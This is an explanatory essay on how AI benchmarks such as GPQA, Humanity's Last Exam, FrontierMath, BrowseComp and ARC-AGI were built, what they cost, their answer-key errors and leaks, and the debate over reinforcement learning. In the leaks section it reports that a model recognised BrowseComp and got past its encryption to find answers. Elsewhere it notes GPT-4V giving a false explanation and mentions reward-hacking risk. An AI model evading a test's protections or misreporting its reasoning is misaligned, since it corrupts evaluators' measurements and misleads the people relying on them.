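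Majmudar and colleagues collected 96 contest puzzles and converted each one whose format allowed it into a matching new puzzle. Two experienced solvers tried 16 pairs, with neither solver seeing both versions of a puzzle, and found the new puzzles plausible. The paper reports that performance held up, but its results average about 92% for the originals and 87% for the conversions. In two groups of harder puzzles, the solvers averaged only 50% on the conversions. With so few solvers and puzzles, the low score could be chance, or some of the conversions could be too hard to solve.

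This method produces at most one new puzzle from each old one, and an expert must still write the original. Neither of these linguistics projects trained a model on its puzzles, so they provide evidence about the quality of synthetic puzzles but not about their value for training. On ARC, synthetic puzzles had become much more useful for training once developers added test-time training.

### New abilities or old ones?

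Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use abilities it already had from pretraining. If the second view is right, scaling up pretraining had given models more ability than their test scores suggested.

The main evidence comes from a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. For example, an untrained model might have a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. After training, it might solve one of them 60% of the time and never solve the other. Its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 30%. But in 100 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model would solve only one.

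Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models (the versions before this training) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In the experiment with 2,000 competition problems, pass@256 fell while pass@1 rose.

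They also compared six training algorithms, including the one used for R1-Zero. With each, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If the base model already had the abilities, the training brought out only some of them.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly helps it find the ones it already has.

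One reply is that pass@*k* rewards luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this stricter measure, the trained models did better for every number of attempts.

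Guessing probably explains part of Yue and colleagues' result, but not all of it. They read the accepted solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 out of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

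Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than the largest commercial systems, so it is less clear how far their result extends beyond those models. They left open whether models trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base models. *The Invisible Leash* also concludes that the usual training mostly preserves what the base model could already solve, but it cites researchers who think this happens only in fields that pretraining covered well, such as mathematics and programming. If those researchers are right, reinforcement learning would add the most on puzzles that are rare in ordinary text.

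*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why the usual method might not teach a model to solve new problems. The model fails every attempt at them, so it has nothing to learn from. The paper argues that training can get past this limit with some outside structure, such as a curriculum in which practice on easier problems prepares the model for harder ones. This would make puzzle generators more valuable, since a program can often make the same kind of puzzle at many levels of difficulty.

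The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that base models can already check their work and go back when they make a mistake. Its title describes the effect of the training as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". This is a middle position, in which most of the ability comes from pretraining but a few different choices can decide whether the model solves a hard problem.

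The evidence so far favours the view that pretraining supplied much of the ability, at least in mathematics and programming, but scale alone did not produce the high scores. Tests usually grade one answer, and DeepSeek-V3 Base scored 15.6% on the AIME that way before its further training. A model that gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts needs a way to pick out the right attempt. ARC's demonstrations help with this, but on an ordinary exam question only the answer key, which the model doesn't have, can identify the right attempt.

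## 2023 to 2026: questions bought from experts, their cost and their errors

From 2023 on, the makers of several prominent tests got their questions from specialists, whom they often paid. GPQA, released in November 2023, has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam covers academic subjects from mathematics to the humanities. FrontierMath has mathematics problems up to research level, and BrowseComp has questions about obscure facts that are on the web but hard to find.

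All four tests are easy to grade. Each question has a short answer, and a program or another model can compare a reply with the answer key. Making sure the key is right is much harder, and the keys often contained errors. FrontierMath's makers eventually found errors in 42% of its problems.

### GPQA: more time checking than writing

GPQA stands for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A". Its questions are meant to be ones that a specialist can answer but a clever person from another field can't, even with a web search. People who had or were working towards a PhD wrote the questions, each with four options. Two other specialists in the same field then tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first had commented. Finally, three people with expertise in other fields tried it with full use of the web.

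The makers paid these people nearly $100 an hour on average and spent about $120,000 in all, or $220 for each of the 546 questions they collected. They estimate that each question took 30 minutes to write, plus 15 minutes for each specialist and 20 minutes for each outsider, so writing took only a quarter of the two-hour total.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the baselines. The outsiders scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although they spent over half an hour per question on average. The specialists agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist later described a clear mistake of their own, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other 26% is an unknown mix of bad questions and mistakes the specialists didn't notice.

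Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if most of the non-specialists answered it wrong and both specialists agreed with the answer key. One specialist could disagree if that person had clearly made a mistake. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026.

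The same list gives 65% as the score of PhD experts on Diamond, but that figure comes from the whole collection. The specialists who checked the Diamond questions agreed with nearly all of the answer keys, because questions were chosen for Diamond based on that agreement. OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to new experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%.

### Humanity's Last Exam: half a million dollars in prizes

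In September 2024 Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) invited experts in every field to send in questions. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, partnered with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Scale AI, the 50 best questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

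The organisers first tested each question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did no better than chance. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts at this stage, of which about 13,000 passed and went on to human reviewers. The first release, in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. The organisers then offered rewards for reports of errors, until Scale AI closed the scheme that March. The final version has 2,500 questions.

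The prize money averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, close to GPQA's $220. But most questions won nothing, so the organisers relied heavily on the appeal of co-authorship. One contributor, whose web page is also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, had 14 questions accepted and won $500 in total.

There is no human baseline for the whole exam, and it's hard to see what a useful one would be, since nobody is an expert in all of its subjects. Every model that Phan and colleagues tested at launch scored below 10%. A year later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 40.4% on the questions without pictures, by Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have almost certainly scored higher.

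### FrontierMath: hours or days per problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems and others reviewed them. The problems had to be new, and the answers had to be easy for a program to check but very hard to guess. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

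On FrontierMath, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It can run code and use up to a million tokens while working, so scores reflect tools and test-time computation as well as the model itself.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, is at research level. *Scientific American* reported that Epoch was offering mathematicians $7,500 for each new problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. At that price, 50 problems cost $375,000, and a training set of 100,000 would cost $750 million.

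In 2025 Epoch ran a competition to set a human baseline. About forty people with strong mathematical backgrounds, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. o4-mini solved 22% of the same problems. People would surely do better with more time, since four and a half hours is very little for problems of this kind.

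The best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath's original problems in November 2024. By October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 had reached 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers and 38% on Tier 4, where the best score had been about 5% when that tier launched. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". That version has 41 private problems, so Astra missed one.

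### BrowseComp: writing a question backwards

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 as a test for models that can search the web. People wrote its 1,266 questions by starting from the answer. BrowseComp's lead author, Jason Wei, proposed the verifier's law a few months later.

The writer picks a fact, such as the title of a research paper, and lists details about the paper. Each detail should fit many papers, but together they should fit only one. In the best-known example, the paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, between 2018 and 2023. The first author had been an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and the fourth at the University of Pennsylvania. Someone who is given the title can confirm all this with a few searches, but finding the title may require looking up authors for thousands of papers.

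This makes questions much easier to write, because the writer never has to do the search. But the writer also can't be sure there is only one answer. Suppose the conference had 5,000 papers in those years, one first author in 200 had gone to Dartmouth, and one fourth author in 50 had gone to Pennsylvania. If the two are unrelated, we would expect 5,000/(200 × 50) = 0.5 papers to fit by accident, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. Another condition that holds for one paper in 20 would cut that chance to about 2.5%. (These rates are invented.) OpenAI told writers to add conditions if they weren't confident the answer was unique.

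The writers also had to show that their questions were hard. GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research all had to fail to answer each question, and the answer could not appear on the first page of results for any of five simple searches. The writers aimed for questions that would take another person more than ten minutes to solve. If other people solved more than 40% of a writer's questions, the writer had to revise them.

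OpenAI then had the same pool of workers try 1,255 of the questions without help from AI, and nobody was given their own questions. They could give up on a question after two hours, and did so on 71% of them. Of the 367 answers they gave, 86% matched the key, or about 25% of all the questions they tried. GPT-4o with web search scored 1.9%, and the finished Deep Research scored 51.5%. OpenAI said it had trained Deep Research on tasks of this type.

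That baseline matters for Thrush and colleagues' argument, which holds only if people do well on a kind of question they have rarely seen. People outside the field did badly on GPQA, the teams did badly on FrontierMath, and even experienced question-writers did badly on BrowseComp. Models often failed these tests where most people fail too, so the failures are weak evidence about whether models have worse biases than people.

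Scores on BrowseComp rose quickly, and by March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 89.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. People had finished only a minority of the questions, and their finished answers had matched the key at a lower rate than GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

### Imitations by the thousand

Because a BrowseComp question starts from facts, a program can write one too. *WebSailor*, a July 2025 paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that does this. The system starts with an obscure person, place or thing and follows links to related ones to build a network of facts. It then turns part of the network into a question and blurs the details, for instance by replacing an exact date with "the early 2010s". The blurring makes the search long because no single search phrase leads to the answer.

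The researchers first trained models to imitate stronger models' successful searches on these questions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% on BrowseComp, while earlier open search systems more than four times as large scored under 3%. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 12.0%.

*WebExplorer*, from September 2025, has a model explore the web around a starting topic and write a question about what it finds. The model then rewrites the question several times, each time removing or blurring the most helpful clue. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these questions scored 15.7%, beating a WebSailor model nine times its size. In March 2026, *OpenSeeker* reported 29.5% after training on 11,700 synthetic examples, without reinforcement learning. The best earlier system with fully public training data had scored 15.3%.

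These systems started from different base models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the questions. Still, a small model trained on suitable questions beat a much larger one, and those questions were cheap. Nobody seems to have an equally cheap source of FrontierMath problems, because their writers have to work out the answer as well as make it hard to find, while BrowseComp writers can take the answer from the web.

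The synthetic questions are probably less reliable than the originals, because no person checks most of them. That may not matter much for training, since RoBERTa learned a good deal from WinoGrande's rough sentences even though many of them would have made poor test items.

### How screening against models collects wrong answers

A question with a wrong answer key has a great advantage in a competition to stump AI, because models will nearly always "fail" it, however well they understand the subject.

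In about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam, the models' answers didn't match the key, so the question passed the filter. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 questions had wrong keys. If all 3,500 of those passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. The better the models are at the sound questions, the fewer of those pass, and the larger the share of wrong keys among the questions that remain.

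Human reviewers were supposed to catch the mistakes, but Phan and colleagues told them they didn't need to check a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Checking often takes longer than that when an expert has made the question as hard as possible.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, was the first to measure the exam's errors. It found the chemistry and biology questions puzzling, so it checked the answers with a team of experts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, give or take 3.7 points. It blamed the exam's practice of rewarding people for questions that stumped models.

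One of the questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and chemists expect it to be solid and fairly reactive, so it is arguably neither noble nor a gas. A model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong, though many chemists would consider that the better answer.

The exam's organisers ran their own checks and found less disagreement. Phan and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions overall and about 18% for a set in biology, chemistry and health. These rates depend on how many experts must object. When one reviewer's objection was enough, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate. Nobody can say which figure is the true error rate, because experts can be wrong too.

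### Repairing the exam

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, to show where their answers consistently differed from the answer key. In-house experts then made the decision on each question. If a question was faulty but fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

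| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The table makes the exam look worse than it is, because many of the repairs were only to the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores give a better idea of how many mattered:

| Model | All questions: original | All questions: revised | Repaired question or answer: original | Repaired question or answer: revised |
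|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions but 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions didn't change, the repaired ones must be about 26% of the total. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same share. So Zhai and colleagues changed something that affects the score in roughly a quarter of the questions without pictures.

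Their corrected answers may favour the models a little. They used the models' answers as evidence of where the key was wrong, so they were more likely to find an error where the models agreed with one another than where the models shared the writer's mistake. But people made the final decisions, and some of the errors are clear once explained. One question was about speeding up a language model by having a second model draft text, which the main model accepts or rejects word by word. The question was how often the main model accepts the draft when both models are the same. In theory it always does, but the key's answer was slightly less than always, because drafting and checking use different computing routines that give slightly different numbers.

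Reviewers paid to check the exam could not confirm the answers to 689 questions, more than a quarter of the total, even with as much help from AI as they wanted. In mathematics, the auditors could usually decide whether a doubtful answer was right, and they judged it wrong for 37% of the questions that failed the first check. In engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't decide.

Wrong answer keys also limit how high an accurate model can score. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly gets about 75%. It could score higher on the original version only by repeating the writers' mistakes, which is possible when a mistake is a common misconception.

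### FrontierMath: from 7% to 42%

Mathematics should be easier to check than chemistry, and Epoch's reviewers had more time than the exam's. Epoch estimated that about 7% of the problems in the original release had errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two small repairs that were already changing scores in January 2026. On one problem, the grading program had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other problem contained an error, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it once it was corrected. Tier 4 had only 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points.

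In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's mathematicians then checked the whole set and released a new version on 12 June.

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The original estimate was too low by a factor of six. Some of the 147 errors may have been too small to change an answer, but even the fatal errors flagged in May would be nearly five times the estimate. Much like GPQA's specialists, the reviewers could read a solution and find it convincing, but to be sure of it they would have had to spend hours or days solving the problem themselves.

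The errors also skewed Epoch's estimate of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch found that models had solved 57% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems at least once. It estimated that the same models would solve no more than 70% even with unlimited attempts. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that 20% of the problems were probably beyond those models. But 43% of the problems had errors, so many that looked too hard may have had the wrong answer.

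Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the rankings stayed broadly similar. That makes sense if the errors were spread over the problems more or less at random, because they would then lower every model's score by a similar proportion. A faulty test can still rank models well in the middle of its range. The faults start to matter near the top, where the few remaining "failures" are mostly caused by errors in the test.

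### Does GPQA have the same problem?

GPQA Diamond seems to have fewer wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong keys in several benchmarks without reading the questions. Item response theory, which exam boards use, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker from the pattern of answers. Better models are normally more likely to choose the official answer, so if they are more likely to choose some other answer, the key may be wrong.

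The method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of the 19,164 questions in the whole audit. On the flagged questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. But GPQA's writers had deliberately made the wrong options tempting, so the strong models may have been misled. Only an expert in the field can reliably tell whether a key is wrong, so the audit treated all the GPQA keys as correct.

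The recent scores also suggest that few of the answer keys are wrong. If models score 96%, at most about 4% of the keys can be wrong, unless the models were trained on the answers or make the same mistakes as the question writers. GPQA's spending on checks seems to have been worthwhile. It paid for five people to try each question, and it selected the Diamond questions for agreement between experts as well as for difficulty.

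Few of the questions in these four tests are easy to check, because confirming an answer key takes a specialist with enough time, and sometimes even that isn't enough. BrowseComp is closest to the sentences and puzzles of earlier years, because anyone can confirm that an answer fits all the clues. But confirming that no other answer fits could require the full search that the question's writer avoided.

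### Keeping the answers secret

These tests have different protections against leaks. OpenAI encrypted BrowseComp and added a canary, a distinctive string of characters that lets developers find the file in their training data and remove it. Humanity's Last Exam published most of its questions but kept some private to see whether models did worse on those. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems.

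Encryption can't stop people from discussing the questions online, where a model with web access may find the answers during the test. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found leaked answers to nine of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. On two others, the model recognised the test and got past the encryption. Correcting for all 11 lowered its score from 86.8% to 86.6%.

The main worry about FrontierMath was that OpenAI funded it. Many of the contributors learned this only after the first problems had come out and OpenAI had announced a high score for o3. Epoch has since disclosed that, as of March 2026, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the rest.

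If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do worse on the ones that OpenAI doesn't have. Epoch made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The model did 10 points worse on the held-back problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 30 points better on those in Tier 4. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce.

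But the comparison could have detected only a large effect. In Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so an unfair advantage of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance. OpenAI also has the text of every problem in those tiers, and could in principle have solved the other 53 itself. The figures are good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the solutions wholesale, but weak evidence against anything subtler.

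Keeping test data private also doesn't stop scores from rising through real improvement. Akhtar and colleagues compared sixty benchmarks and found that those with private test data lasted no longer than public ones.

### How long the questions lasted

Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores are saturated. In its last ranking, from September 2026, the top three models scored between 94.7% and 95.5%. That 0.8-point gap is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.5 points for scores that high on 198 questions, so the ranking doesn't show which of the three is best.

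Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that tests like these had reached the end of their usefulness. As Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises his argument, a new test has to give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, being short, being easy to grade, and having human experts outperform the models. By then Epoch AI was already testing models on unsolved problems, which have no answer key that could contain errors.

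In the table, a test is near saturation when a model scores within about 10 points of full marks. The date for Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath is a guess based on the score on the harder Tier 4.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Near saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | by February 2026 (95%) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | probably by September 2026 |
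| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | not by February 2026 (40%) |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | 51.5% | about March 2026 (89%) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | September 2026 (98%) |

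## 2024 to 2026: word puzzles, picture puzzles and unfamiliar games

Specialists had to write the questions for tests like GPQA and FrontierMath. Other test makers collected puzzles that mainly require general knowledge and ingenuity, so that ordinary people could check the answers and often work them out too.

*REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) presents 333 rebuses, puzzles that spell out a word or name with pictures, letters and symbols. Nine people made them by hand, and each comes with a category. One from "Towns in Massachusetts" shows a photograph of the actress Sharon Stone with the text "-6.35kg". That weight is one stone in British measure, and taking "Stone" away from her name leaves the town of Sharon. Solving the puzzle may take a while, but anyone who knows the answer can see at once that it works.

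GPT-4V solved this puzzle but gave a false explanation. It declined to name the woman for privacy reasons, then assumed she had a common first name, "such as Sharon". REBUS grades only the final answer, so the answer counted as fully correct.

For a human baseline, Gritsevskiy and colleagues paid seven people to try 45 to 50 puzzles each, which gave about one attempt per puzzle in the set. Participants had up to five minutes per puzzle and could search the web, including by image.

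| | Easy (191) | Medium (114) | Hard (28) | All 333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.8% | 84.1% | 53.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 32.5% | 7.1% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4V | 33.0% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.3% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

People could search the web, while the models had only the picture, the category and a short prompt. But web search doesn't explain most of the gap. On puzzles that most human solvers could do without an image search, people scored 80.1% and GPT-4o scored 46.9%.

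The two LLaVA models give the clearest comparison of sizes. The larger one solved 6 puzzles and the smaller one solved 5. GPT-4o, the newest model tested, did much better than GPT-4V, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two differ in size. The set also reflects its makers' tastes, since nearly 28% of the answers are towns in Massachusetts, a favourite topic of one of them.

### Radio puzzles and reasoning models

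Wu and colleagues chose radio puzzles because the answers are hard to find and easy to verify, and collected 594 from thirteen years of transcripts. Models also found the answers easier to verify than to find. When given the right answer and asked to explain why it was correct, they quickly did so, even for puzzles they had failed to solve.

Reasoning at length added 27 points to Claude Sonnet 3.7's score, and R1 scored 25 points more than V3, the model it was built from. According to Wu and colleagues, these models had learned to reason on mathematics and code, which are very different from wordplay. Training on plentiful mathematics and code questions had therefore improved performance on wordplay questions, which are scarce.

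The size of the benefit varied. OpenAI's o1 solved 61% of the puzzles, o3-mini 48% at its highest setting and R1 36%, although all three scored similarly on GPQA. R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 puzzles. One of these was to find a five-letter word of two syllables that gains a third syllable when its middle letter is replaced with the preceding letter of the alphabet. After giving up, R1 answered "penne" and "penné", which don't fit the rule and hadn't appeared in its reasoning. The programme had received 370 correct answers to that puzzle.

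### Twenty-four thousand puzzles that nobody had to commission

On the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, hobbyists post puzzles they already know the answer to and mark the reply that solves them. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) turned twelve years of these posts into a benchmark of 23,777 puzzles, leaving out questions that moderators had closed or that had no accepted answer. The puzzles include riddles, ciphers, logic grids and wordplay, and a third have pictures.

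Sharma and colleagues tested nine models on 255 text puzzles, including any hints the puzzle's writer had posted. GPT-6.1 scored highest at 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 28.3%. A simple text comparison matched only about half of the correct answers, because people and models word things differently, so a language model judged the rest. They tried three different judges, and no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points.

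| | GPT-6.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with hints: hints shown | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Puzzles with hints: hints removed | 44.7% | 35.0% |
| 100 picture puzzles: picture shown | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| 100 picture puzzles: picture removed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Text puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Text puzzles posted in May or June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% |

Only 40 of the 255 puzzles had hints. Removing the hints lowered scores most on puzzles with two or more, where GPT-6.1 lost 23.5 points and Opus 5.5 lost 26.3. GPT-6.1 scored about 80% on the puzzles that never had hints, so the hinted ones are much harder, probably because writers add hints when solvers are stuck.

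The picture test shows that the models use the pictures, but that they can solve roughly three in ten of these puzzles from the text alone. Memorised answers don't seem to be the reason, since without the picture both models did at least as well on the newest puzzles as on the old ones.

### Were the old puzzles easier because models had seen them?

Training data for six of the nine models ended by the end of April 2026, so those models couldn't have seen the 56 test puzzles posted in May and June. All six did worse on those puzzles than on ones from 2020 or earlier, by about 11 points on average. The other three models, whose developers give June 2026 as the cutoff, might have seen some of the new puzzles, but they did worse too, by an average of 15 points. If memorised answers to the older puzzles were the main cause, these three should have lost less than the other six. It seems more likely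 that the recent puzzles are harder, especially for weaker models. Memorisation may still have had some effect, since the standard error of each model's drop is about 8 points.

All nine models returned an answer on 193 puzzles. At least one model solved 176 of these (91%), whereas GPT-6.1 by itself solved 77%. No model solved the other 17. Only three of the 17 were riddles, although 75 of the 193 puzzles were. Three of the 17 involve steganography, the hiding of a message in something that looks innocent, such as the layout of a text. Sharma and colleagues converted the web pages to plain text, so a few puzzles may have lost clues in bold type or colour.

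Sharma and colleagues compared the models with each other, not with people. An accepted answer shows that somebody solved the puzzle, usually one of the site's many other users, though in 298 cases the puzzle's writer posted the solution. The filtering also removed 4,054 puzzles with no accepted answer, probably including those nobody could solve. One person working alone might get far fewer than 74.8% of the 255 puzzles right, so the remaining 25% doesn't measure a gap between models and people.

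### What the archive means for scarcity

At the assumed price of $30 per item, commissioning 23,777 puzzles would have cost about $713,000. Instead, hobbyists wrote them for fun and put them on the web, where AI developers could collect them. This weakens one step in the argument by Thrush and colleagues, who inferred that metalinguistic sentences are rare in training data because they take so long to write. Items that take long to write are rare only if few people want to write them. The argument still works for sentences with two carefully matched endings, which have no comparable following.

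The Puzzling Stack Exchange archive is also large enough to train on. It has more than 14,000 text-only puzzles with accepted answers, and Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment needed only 2,000 mathematics problems. Grading would be the obstacle, because a program can't reliably recognise a correct answer to a riddle by matching text, and training against a language model's judgment risks reward hacking.

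Rarity within the archive also explains little about which puzzles are hard. Mathematics is the second most common tag, yet five of the 17 unsolved puzzles have it. The "enigmatic puzzle" tag applies to more than a tenth of the collection and was one of the two hardest common tags for every model.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 24% to 91% in a year

ARC Prize could not rely on hobbyists, because its tests need puzzles that aren't on the web. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same coloured grids as the original but needs longer chains of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new tasks took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the old ones. Testing with more than 400 untrained people confirmed that every task was solvable.

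The best entry in that year's contest scored 24.03%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' test-time training and added a lot of synthetic data. Its model had only 4 billion parameters. Commercial models then improved quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when the top five models were within 2 points of each other.

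Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, caught up almost as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in that year's contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner had scored on the private tasks.

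*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step reviews their solutions. The model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder had to compress it heavily to fit the contest's hardware. He attributes the result to many choices about design, training and computation at answering time, rather than to any single component.

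### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with 135 short games. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but don't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

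In one game, tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The player has to discover that it is a maze, that the guards matter and where to go. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones.

An in-house studio made the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that thinking of an idea was often harder than programming it. Designers couldn't use letters, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go", and their games couldn't resemble existing ones. To test whether two of their own games were too alike, they looked for one program that could play both. If it was at most half as long as a separate program for each game combined, the games were probably too alike.

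Checking was partly automatic. Programs pressed random keys for up to a million steps to check that nobody could finish any level by luck, except perhaps the easy first one. They also replayed recorded games to confirm that the same moves always led to the same result. Only people could show whether a game was too obscure, so the studio tested 414 candidate games on members of the public and ended up with 135.

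A program can easily detect a win, so the games suit reinforcement learning. ARC Prize believed that training on large numbers of imitation puzzles had already weakened its first two tests, so it published only 25 of the games and made the private ones harder and deliberately different. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 and uses the other 55 for the contest.

### How people did

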